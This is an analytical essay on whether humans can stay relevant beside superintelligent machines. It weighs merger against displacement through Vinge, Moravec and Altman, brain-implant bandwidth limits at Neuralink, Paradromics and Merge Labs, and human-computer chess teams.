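# Can humans stay relevant beside superintelligent machines? The case for merging and the case for displacement

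## The question: join the machines or be displaced by them

A superintelligence is a machine, or a system of machines, that exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but engineers, philosophers and novelists have argued for decades about what would happen to people if somebody did. Some hope for merger, in which people join their minds to machines (through an implant, a screen or a copy of the brain in software) and so share the machines' abilities. Others expect displacement, in which people lose their role in production, war and decision-making, whether or not they also die out. Both camps tend to assume that whoever is more capable decides who matters.

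### Vinge's two roads

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the question its modern form. He first wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people drive change faster than people can follow or predict.

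The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will design better machines than people can. Those machines will design better ones still, and human intelligence will fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge doubted it would be, writing that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

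Vinge saw two main routes to superhuman intelligence. In the first, artificial intelligence (AI), engineers build machines that surpass people. In the second, which he called intelligence amplification, networks and interfaces make people more capable, until a person and a computer together count as superhuman. He expected amplification to be much easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. *The Coming Technological Singularity* proposes projects including chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and direct links between brains and machines.

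Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be the safer route, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge worried that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. He saw amplification as another way to reach the Singularity, while later writers have more often presented it as a way to survive one.

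### Altman's choice and Moravec's succession

Sam Altman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, presented that later view as a choice in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He guessed that humanity would either work out "what a successful merge looks like" or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. Altman thought a merge was probably the best case, partly because it would prevent a conflict between two species. He also thought it had already begun, with phones directing what people do, social media feeds determining how they feel and search engines determining what they think.

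Those examples are odd for a hopeful essay, because they show machines steering people, and Altman admitted that he found the steering very hard to resist. He would count close friendship with a chatbot as a merge, along with electrodes in the brain. Under so loose a definition, the human may not gain any ability. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) draw a sharper distinction between an enhancement, which alters a person's own functioning, and a mere tool, such as a calculator, which gets the multiplication right without making its owner better at arithmetic. They also find the argument for merging in Elon Musk's statements that people will become obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by joining with AI, but they remark that the details of how this would happen are much less clear.

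The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humans. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) forecast machines equal to humans within forty years, by 2028. He started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that researchers understood best. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that the retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve ten times a second, and that a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, or a billion instructions per second in total. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions per second. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the compromise figure moves the date by only about seven years, which helps to explain his confidence. But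 the calculation covers only hardware, and Moravec had much less evidence to go on for software.

Moravec's case for displacement rests on a theory of inheritance. People pass on both genes and culture, which includes language, books and machines. Human bodies have had to carry culture only because machines could not yet maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Once they can, Moravec wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job", and the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not lament this. In *The Universal Robot*, he described intelligent machines as the children of our minds. They would run the companies, do the research and expand into space, while people stayed on an Earth kept as a nature preserve.

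Yet Moravec also looked for a way for humans to join the machines. He dismissed genetic improvement, arguing that a superhuman made of protein and slow neurons would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He thought only moving the whole mind into a computer would be enough. The poet and critic Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, replied that mortality may shape human life so deeply that on the day man makes himself immortal "he makes himself extinct". If Leithauser is right, a complete enough merger is hard to tell apart from displacement. He also complained that Moravec had not addressed whether some human activity will always be beyond machines.

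### The argument in steps

Vinge, Altman and Moravec each argue in their own way, but a common argument for displacement runs as follows:

1. Machines will come to exceed people at practically every cognitive task.
2. Competition in trade and war rewards capability, so those who rely on the more capable worker, weapon or adviser win out over those who do not.
3. Those who add no capability lose their place.
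4. So people must close the capability gap between themselves and machines, or lose their place.

Supporters of merger accept the three premises but dispute the conclusion, arguing that people can close the gap by joining with the machines. This assumes that the person will keep adding something to the pair as the machine improves, and that whoever comes out of the merger will still be the person who went in. Moravec's remark about second-rate robots challenges the first assumption, and Leithauser's remark about extinction challenges the second.

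Someone who rejects both merger and displacement has to reject an earlier step in the argument. They could deny that competition must go on unchecked, although Vinge held that competition makes the outcome unavoidable. They could also deny that people must become more capable to keep a place in the world.

On the first premise, test results from late 2026 show machines that are very strong but uneven. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, leads an independent scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports OpenAI's own account that 35 of 322 proteins its GPT-6.2 helped to design, about 11 percent, attached to their targets in the laboratory. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #196*,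 reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. He also finds AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the lack of a precise figure is no sign of slow progress. The claim that machines will exceed people at practically everything is still a forecast, which these results do not establish, and forecasts of the date differ widely. Moravec's forty years end in 2028 and Vinge's window ends in 2030, while most of the guesses that Altman had heard in Silicon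 Valley fell between 2025 and 2075.

### Four ways to matter

The third premise depends on the word "place", which covers at least four kinds of relevance. People have economic relevance if someone pays for their work, military relevance if armed force depends on them, and political relevance if their claims and decisions bind others. They may also be relevant because they are valued for their own sake.

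People often have one kind of relevance without the others. A pensioner who has outlived her family and friends has political relevance and little else. No employer pays her and no army wants her, but her vote counts and the state owes her a monthly pension. A small child earns nothing and can neither vote nor fight, but his parents would give up almost anything for him. A dictatorship's generals need a conscript to hold a trench, but he has no say in the war, earns next to nothing, and will be replaced if he dies. A seasonal fruit picker in a foreign country has economic relevance there, and perhaps no other kind.

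The premise is plausible for the fruit picker and the conscript, because a machine that picks faster or fights better removes the reason anyone wanted them. It looks wrong for the child, who isn't loved for what he produces, and for the pensioner, who keeps her claim on the state after she stops being useful.

Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that the child and the pensioner live among other people who work, pay taxes, serve in armies and honour the claims of those who do not. If every human lost economic and military relevance at once, only the machines and whoever controls them would be left to play that supporting role. The lives of children and pensioners today cannot settle the harder question of whether the other two kinds of relevance could survive on their own.

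### Measuring what the person adds

The reply from merger needs a test of whether a person still adds anything. The human contribution, C, is the performance of person and machine together minus the performance of the machine alone:

C = performance(person + machine) − performance(machine)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right. A doctor, who would get 80 right on her own, checks its answers. She corrects 7 of its 10 mistakes but wrongly overrules 3 of its 90 correct answers. Together they score 90 + 7 − 3 = 94, so C = 94 − 90 = +4.

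A better machine now gets 98 right. The doctor, working as before, corrects 1 of its 2 mistakes and again spoils 3 good answers, which gives 98 + 1 − 3 = 96 and C = 96 − 98 = −2. Her skill has not declined, but she has fewer mistakes to catch and just as many chances to do harm.

The same arithmetic holds in general for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the machine errs at rate e, and the person fixes a share f of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers, then

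C = f × e − s × (1 − e)

and C turns negative once e falls below s / (f + s). For the doctor's original habits, the break-even point comes at about 4.5 errors in 100. Even a perfect checker, who fixes everything and spoils nothing, cannot add more than e. On such tasks the human contribution must shrink towards zero as the machine approaches perfection, however good the person is. Open-ended work, such as choosing which question to study, has no ceiling of this kind, and there the formula for X-rays does not apply.

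In the second case the doctor still does far better with the machine (96) than without it (80). The partnership looks like a success to her, but the hospital would get better readings from the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review that pooled many experiments, draws a similar distinction between augmentation, where the pair beats the person alone, and synergy, where the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. It found no synergy on average. C could still be positive in some of the experiments, because where the person was the stronger partner, the pair could beat the machine and still fall short of the person. The experiments, from 2024 or earlier, also used weaker machines than those of late 2026.

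C measures only performance. A hospital might keep the doctor at C = −2 because patients want a human to be accountable for the diagnosis. It might also dismiss her at C = +4 because her salary exceeds the value of four better readings.

Eight cases are relevant to the rest of the argument, but none tests the first premise, that machines will do better than people at practically every cognitive task.

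| Case | Part of the argument it tests |
|---|---|
| Brain implants | Conclusion and merger reply: can a faster link between brain and computer close the capability gap? |
| Human-computer chess teams | Merger reply: does C stay positive as the machine improves? Premise 3: do people still value human players who lose to machines? |
| Emulated brains | Merger reply: can people keep up by becoming software, and are they still the same people? |
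| Horses and engines | Premises 2 and 3 in the economy: what happens to a worker's pay when a machine does the job better? |
| Owners who do not work | Premise 3: can property secure a place for people who add no capability? |
| Air combat and drones | Premise 2 in war: does competition push the human out of the decision? |
| Neanderthals, conquests and small states | Premises 2 and 3 in history: does the more capable side displace the other? |
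| The 2026 proposals to slow AI | Premise 2: can rivals agree to limit the race? |

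## Brain implants: what Neuralink and Merge Labs can and cannot add

In 1993, Vinge proposed linking brains directly to machines, and several companies now make devices that do this. These devices, called brain-computer interfaces, carry signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. The best known of the companies is Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. Its users so far are volunteers in clinical trials who have lost the use of their limbs or their speech. Musk's larger aim is to help people keep up with AI.

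### The bandwidth argument

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neurobiologists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote Musk as saying that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is "just too slow". His reasoning seems to run as follows. A computer can take in millions of bits a second (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). A person at a keyboard supplies a tiny fraction of that, so the computer must either wait for the person or proceed without them. The faster the machine, the more work it could have done during the wait, and the stronger the temptation to leave the person out. A direct link to the brain would let people pass on their thoughts as fast as they have them, so they could take part in the machine's work while it happens and become "symbiotic with AI".

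A faster link between brain and computer will let people send more only if they think faster than they type. Even then, they will stay relevant only if what they send improves the result.

### From neuron to command

Neuralink's implant, the N1, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgeon sets the implant into the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Moving a cursor then works like this:

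1. The person tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it. Neurons in the motor cortex fire, although the signal no longer reaches the muscles.
2. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses, called spikes, from neurons close to them, and the implant transmits the recording wirelessly.
3. A program called a decoder converts the pattern of spikes into an intended movement. Engineers train it on sessions in which they already know what the person was trying to do.
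4. The computer moves the cursor or clicks. The person sees the result and corrects it.

According to Neuralink's own account, summarised in Tesla Mag (2026), participants stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes and simply move the cursor where they want it.

Typing and speech need different decoders. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a hospital trial in which participants attempted finger movements that stood for keys. Software translated these attempts into letters, and a language model then edited the letters into a coherent sentence. Some of the text therefore comes from English patterns the model learned, not from the participant's brain.

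The signals also drift because electrodes shift slightly and the brain's activity changes from day to day, so a decoder that worked on Monday may be inaccurate by Friday. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, according to Chip.pl. The company has now trained software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them unlabelled, to find patterns that stay stable as the raw signal changes. For some participants, this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. Neuralink has also tried a cursor that jumps straight to the target, so the decoder doesn't have to reconstruct the whole path of an imagined mouse movement.

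### What the trials have measured

The number of people who had received a Neuralink implant rose from 21 in January 2026 to more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start LINK, a trial for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for deciding whether a device can be sold. The FDA has not approved Neuralink's device for sale.

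Most of the performance figures come from Neuralink itself. The company tests cursor control with a game in which the player clicks targets on a grid. According to Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, the score depends on the number of correct targets per minute, minus mistakes, and on the size of the grid and the number of click types. The public version's grid has 35 × 35 = 1,225 cells, so selecting one takes about 10.3 bits. In October 2026 the company announced that a participant, P15, had reached 11.32 bits per second, beating its earlier record of 10.39. On the public grid, with one type of click, that would be roughly 66 correct targets a minute. Neuralink puts the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second.

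This result is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands, but the best implant user in the world still points at things only slightly faster than an ordinary office worker on the company's own test.

The speech result comes from VOICE, a separate Neuralink trial for people who cannot speak. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8 percent of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to the Russian news item *«Телепатия»: Neuralink позволяет пациентам с БАС быстро преобразовывать мысли в текст* (2026). Neuralink likened this to normal conversation but published no direct comparison, according to the same item. The speed is a little over half the company's target of 140 words a minute, which it describes as the pace of conversation. In the hospital trial, the faster participant managed 22 words a minute but got only 1.6 percent of them wrong.

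A rival company, Paradromics, reports a much higher rate. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, by Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, describes an experiment on two sheep with electrodes implanted in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. The researchers played the sheep rapid sequences of tones and used a decoder to infer each tone from the brain activity. The decoder recovered an average of 202 bits per second from one sheep and 230 from the other. The rate peaked when each tone lasted about ten milliseconds. At that speed, about a hundred tones a second, each tone yielded about two bits, the equivalent of telling four tones apart without error.

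Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims on this basis that the company's device is more than 20 times faster than the first results from systems such as Neuralink's. But the experimenters, not the sheep, chose the tones, and the test measured how much information about those tones the electrodes could recover. This is a sensible way to compare hardware, and Perkins and colleagues designed the test so that only the hardware would limit the result. It did not measure how fast a sheep or a person could deliberately send information through the device.

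The human results are also reported in different units. A target could be anywhere on the grid, so each click carries the full 10.3 bits. English is highly predictable, so each letter carries only about one bit. At five letters a word, 75 words a minute comes to 6.25 bits per second, which is less than the cursor record, though most people would find the speech far more useful.

| Result | Rate | What the bits describe | Who measured it |
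|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor record, one participant | 11.32 bits/s | Cells picked on a grid | Neuralink |
| Average mouse user | 8 to 10 bits/s | Cells picked on a grid | Neuralink |
| Speech trial, one participant | 75 words a minute, about 6 bits/s | Predictable English | Neuralink |
| Attempted finger typing, one participant | 22 words a minute, about 2 bits/s | Predictable English | Hospital researchers |
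| Two sheep | 202 and 230 bits/s | Tones that the experimenters chose | Paradromics |

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister think the delay lies in the brain, and that a faster link will not remove it. They begin with an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The result is low because it counts each character as only one bit. Treating the 26 letters and the space as equally likely would give almost 5 bits per keystroke, or nearly 50 bits per second for the typist. Zheng and Meister reject that count because typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

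One typist is weak evidence, so Zheng and Meister collected measurements from several decades of laboratory work and competitions. Memorising binary digits runs at 4.9 bits per second, playing the video game StarCraft at 10, following spoken English at about 13, memorising a pack of cards at 17.7, reading at 28 to 45, and recognising objects at 30 to 50. The figure of 10 is therefore a rough summary of a range from about 5 to 50. The results also depend a good deal on how the researchers count. The table gives 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages, although listeners generally keep up with speakers.

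The best evidence that thought itself is also slow comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. It answers an objection Musk could make, that all of these tasks pass through the eyes, ears or hands and thought might be faster. Solvers study the cube first and then solve it from memory, so the time spent taking it in can be separated from the time spent moving. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the inspection took about 5.5 seconds and the moves took a little over 7. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver absorbed 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. Inspection took almost half the total time, when it should have taken only a small part if the fingers were the main limit.

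Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the belief that we have many thoughts at once waiting to be expressed. A person could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once, but thoughts come one at a time. In 2024, Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he use a telephone instead.

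The record of 11.32 bits per second fits that prediction well, but the decoder has limits of its own, and it may be a coincidence that they are currently close to those of a hand on a mouse. The case for a limit in the brain will be much stronger if better decoders and more electrodes bring no further gain. Zheng and Meister would find it hard to explain a participant picking targets at 50 bits per second.

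Paradromics' reply, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, counts 14 major groups of joints in the body, gives each 10 possible positions, and samples them 10 times a second. Each position takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the total is 14 × 3.32 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second, more than 40 times the typist's rate. The calculation assumes that every joint can be in any position at each sample, regardless of where it was a tenth of a second earlier and what the other joints are doing. Counting the keys on a keyboard overstates a typist's rate in the same way, because it ignores how predictable English spelling is. A walking person's knees and hips are about as predictable, so the true figure must be well below 465.

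Paradromics, which sells high-rate brain implants, has another, stronger argument. In its example, a player at a carnival game shoots a basketball at the left hoop when a picture of a cat appears and at the right hoop for a dog. The decision takes one bit. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot arm shoot, but would miss nearly everything that makes the game worth playing. Zheng and Meister recommend voice commands for paralysed people who can speak, and spoken descriptions of the scene for blind people. Paradromics replies that reading about the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. The company has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but patients who want to feel an arm move as their own have good reason to want more than ten bits per second.

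That does little for Musk's argument, which concerns people directing machines that think. People direct such machines by making decisions, which is what Zheng and Meister measured. An implant might also pick up signals that the person never chose to send. Perkins and colleagues say spare capacity could be used to decode mood and error signals, among other things, so a machine might detect that its user had noticed a mistake before the user said so. This could make the machine a more responsive assistant, but the user would still make decisions at the same rate as before.

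### A day's worth of instructions

Suppose that a person works an eight-hour day steering AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. At 10 bits per second, the day carries

10 bits/s × 3,600 s/hour × 8 hours = 288,000 bits.

With 1,000 agents, each gets 288 bits. At one bit per character and five characters per word, that is about 58 English words, or a short email. The next table repeats the calculation for the top of Zheng and Meister's range and for a hypothetical person who could send data as fast as the sheep's link can carry it.

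| Rate | Bits in a day | Each of 1,000 agents | Each of 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits/s | 288,000 | 58 words | 0.3 bits |
| 50 bits/s | 1,440,000 | 288 words | 1.4 bits |
| 200 bits/s | 5,760,000 | 1,152 words | 5.8 bits, about one word |

At the ordinary human rate of communication, a person with a million agents cannot give each one even a yes or no. An implant that made communication 20 times faster would allow one word per agent, but running 20 times as many agents would cancel that gain.

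The calculation also overestimates how much instruction one person can give, because it leaves no time for reading what the agents produce. At 28 bits per second, the lower figure for reading, a person who read all day would get through about 160 words from each of the 1,000 agents and have no time to answer them.

But few people would steer 1,000 agents this way. The head of a company with 1,000 employees sends one memo to everybody, settles the disputes that reach her, and relies on managers for the rest, instead of writing 58 words to each employee every morning. She can be firmly in charge at ten bits per second, as long as her staff understand what she wants and do it. A person with a slow link to AI could be in charge in the same sense. But they would have no way to check most of the work, and a brain implant offers very little help with that.

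### A thought that starts an agent

In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant in the speech trial, building and testing new features with him. With one feature, he thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries out the task on his computer on its own. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that Neuralink presents this as a first illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would make possible. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tried the feature with one participant and has published no figures on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

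An able-bodied person could give the agent the same command through a microphone, and it would do the same work. The implant gives a man who cannot speak something that other people already have, which is a great deal, but neither he nor the person at the microphone takes part in what the agent does next, so this kind of joining is delegation. Erler and Müller would presumably class the agent as a mere tool, like their calculator. The example is also an odd illustration of a faster link, because a command of a dozen words needs only about 60 bits, and an agent that works alone needs a fast link less than any other kind of machine.

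The line between user and machine is less clear when the machine supplies the words. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He moves a cursor with the implant, and Grok has suggested replies for him and drafted some of the answers he posted online. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* asks who is really speaking, Smith or Musk's software. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who works on the ethics of brain implants, describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

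The trade-off makes words per minute a poor measure of a merger. Suppose Smith picks one of four suggested replies, each 40 words long. He has sent two bits, and 40 words appear on the screen. Better suggestions would raise his output to hundreds of words a minute, but he would still contribute only two bits per reply. That may be enough if one of the four replies matches what he meant. If none does, he has to either send one anyway or take longer to say what he means, and on a tiring day he may well send one anyway.

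### Merge Labs and the whole brain

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which is trying to bring about the merge he hoped for in 2017. The company announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Its scientific founders include the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro, as well as Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who previously built ultrasound devices for the brain at a non-profit.

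Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound because electrodes detect only the neurons right next to them. The most ambitious implants reach a few millimetres into the brain, usually in one place, and inserting them deeper raises the risk of damage and scarring. Ultrasound travels many centimetres through tissue, enough to reach almost the whole brain, and Norman says it can resolve details of about 100 microns, a tenth of a millimetre. But a patch of brain that size contains many neurons, and ultrasound alone gives only a weak picture of their activity. The company therefore wants to put specially designed proteins into the neurons. These proteins would respond to the cell's activity in a way that shows up clearly on ultrasound.

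Most of this technology is not yet usable in patients. Merge Labs needs an ultrasound device that is both small enough and powerful enough. The device might at first rest on the membrane around the brain and later, if possible, sit outside the head. The company has not said how it would get the proteins into the neurons. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but adds that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years and says "there's still a lot of scientific risk".

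If Merge Labs succeeds, its device would record far more of the brain's activity with much less surgery, and many more people might agree to have one. But even recording the whole brain would not remove the limit that Zheng and Meister describe, which is that a person has only one train of thought at a time. To get past that limit, a device would have to change how the brain thinks, which means writing to it as well as reading from it. Shapiro says that ultrasound might be able to modulate brain activity, and that other researchers are working on it. Devices that write to the brain have had discouraging results so far. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on retinal implants, which stimulate cells in the eye with signals from a camera, every recipient is still legally blind.

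### Would a merger keep the peace?

Altman also argues that merging would prevent a conflict between two species. That argument doesn't depend on a fast link, because ten bits per second might be enough if merging gave people and machines the same interests.

It is not obvious that a brain implant would prevent conflict between humans and machines. Humans have fought each other throughout history despite belonging to one species, and have got along well with dogs for thousands of years. Conflict comes from incompatible goals, and a device that carries commands out of the motor cortex does not change either side's goals. The two sides would have more of a shared interest if the machine could not work without the person. The person would then be safe for as long as the machine needed them, which would depend on whether they still contributed anything.

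A merger would also have to include nearly everyone. Neuralink has implanted its device in about 30 people, and AI systems with no human attached would keep running no matter how many more people received one. People without implants would then face both the machines and the merged humans, and one of Vinge's reviewers had already warned him about an amplified elite. Altman could answer that merged people would want to protect their unmerged parents and friends, which nobody can assume of a purely artificial mind. This is the best point in favor of his argument, but it assumes that merging wouldn't change who people are.

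Another difficulty is that whoever runs the connection could influence the user. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI writes that such interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and work with "limited and noisy signals". The noisier the signal, the more the software has to guess, and whoever trains the software decides how it guesses. Users would find it hard to notice a small bias towards one shop, news source or turn of phrase, because the result would appear on the screen as if they had intended it. An army that gave its soldiers implants would have the same influence over them.

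People with brain implants depend on the company that made the device, and could be harmed even if it meant well. Some weeks after Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had his operation, threads pulled back from his brain, leaving fewer working electrodes. Neuralink changed how its software processed the signals, and his performance improved. He could get that fix only because the company was still operating. The main makers of retinal implants have gone out of business, and Zheng and Meister describe those companies' patients as carrying abandoned hardware in their eyes.

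Defenders of implants can point out, as Altman did, that phones already give companies this kind of influence. But someone who distrusts a phone can put it away or buy another brand, while replacing an implant takes brain surgery. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring companies to let users keep their own decoders, switch off any AI suggestions and take their data to a competitor. These rules would greatly weaken the objection for implants that only read from the brain. It would remain serious for any device that writes to the brain, because the device could alter the user's judgement of whether it is working as it should.

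### Too late to help?

Even a perfect implant would have to arrive in time. In a post of 30 October 2026, reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), Musk wrote that output through Neuralink's device will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing "in a few years". Neuralink has published no date or figure for this. In 2024 he similarly expected to beat the world record by orders of magnitude in the years to come, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh's best score that July was 9.51 bits per second, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the enthusiasts' site ElonX. The record of October 2026, 27 months later, is 19 percent higher.

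Zheng and Meister use the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years. At that rate, computers more than doubled in power over the same 27 months, before counting any improvement in AI software. The 19 percent gain in bits per second on a grid can't be compared directly with that doubling, because the two measure different things. Still, the grid speed is slowly approaching the limit of what a hand can do, while computing power has no such limit in sight.

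Trials will take longer than engineering. Participants in LINK should expect to commit about 24 months, and the FDA may then take 12 to 18 months to review an application for sale, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). If the first participants joined in November 2026 and nothing went wrong, their follow-up and the review would end between late 2029 and the middle of 2030. This estimate leaves out the time to recruit everyone else and prepare the application. The approval would cover people with severe paralysis. The speech trial, an earlier-stage study, runs until October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. Trials in healthy people who want to keep up with AI would have to come after all this, and regulators would probably accept much less risk for them.

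AI might speed up the research, as OpenAI expects it to at Merge Labs. It could design better proteins and decoders within weeks, but finding out whether a thread stays in place for two years, or whether a gene therapy causes harm after five, would still take years. And if AI is good enough to compress decades of neuroscience into a few years, it is already well ahead of the people the implants are supposed to help. This objection is considerably weaker if governments slow AI down or AI progress stalls for other reasons, since implants could then have decades to mature.

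Embryo selection, another proposal for raising human ability, is slower still. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have several embryos tested and choose the one whose genes predict the highest score on a trait such as intelligence. The prediction is rough, and parents can only choose among the embryos they have, so one round of selection would yield a somewhat cleverer child well within the normal human range. Larger gains would need many rounds, each taking a generation unless laboratories learn to breed from embryos directly. The child would also still have a brain of ordinary neurons, which Moravec regarded as the basic handicap. A child selected as an embryo in December 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn twenty in 2047, seventeen years after the end of Vinge's window.

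## Chess after the machines won: teams, and the survival of the human game

A person can join with a machine without surgery by working with it. In 1993 Vinge proposed chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and players began holding them five years later. Chess is a good test of merger because every game has a result and because chess programs, called engines, have gone from weak to superhuman within one lifetime. Large numbers of people also kept playing chess against each other after the machines won.

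### Two amateurs and three computers

Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, was also the main promoter of humans teaming up with chess computers. In 1985 he beat 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg, as Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He also narrowly won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. According to Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov estimates that in 1977 computers already played better than all but the top 5 percent of humans.

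Kasparov then tried playing with a computer as his partner, a format he called Advanced Chess. In June 1998 he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each man could consult a chess program and a database of past games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The engine was meant to calculate and catch blunders, while the human supplied the plan and picked the moves worth examining. Players came to call such a pair a centaur.

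In 2005 the server Playchess.com hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could use any help they liked. The winning team, ZackS, consisted of two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and notes that some grandmasters in the field were 1,000 points stronger.

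Those numbers come from the Elo system, which predicts a player's average score when a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a lead of 400 rating points raises the stronger player's to about 0.91. A grandmaster with a 1,000-point lead would have an expected score of about 0.997, and so would expect to concede about 0.3 points to the amateurs over 100 games without computers. In the final, both teams used computers, and the amateurs beat a grandmaster and his colleague 2½ to 1½.

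Kasparov's explanation, quoted by Los Thunderlads in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, was that the pair had "coached" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Sixteen years later, De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) still offered business readers this conclusion as a guide to working with AI.

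One tournament with a four-game final is too little evidence for that conclusion. The result does show that the computers had nearly eliminated the difference between a grandmaster and a club player. It is weaker evidence of what the humans contributed, because nobody knows how the amateurs' engines would have done playing alone.

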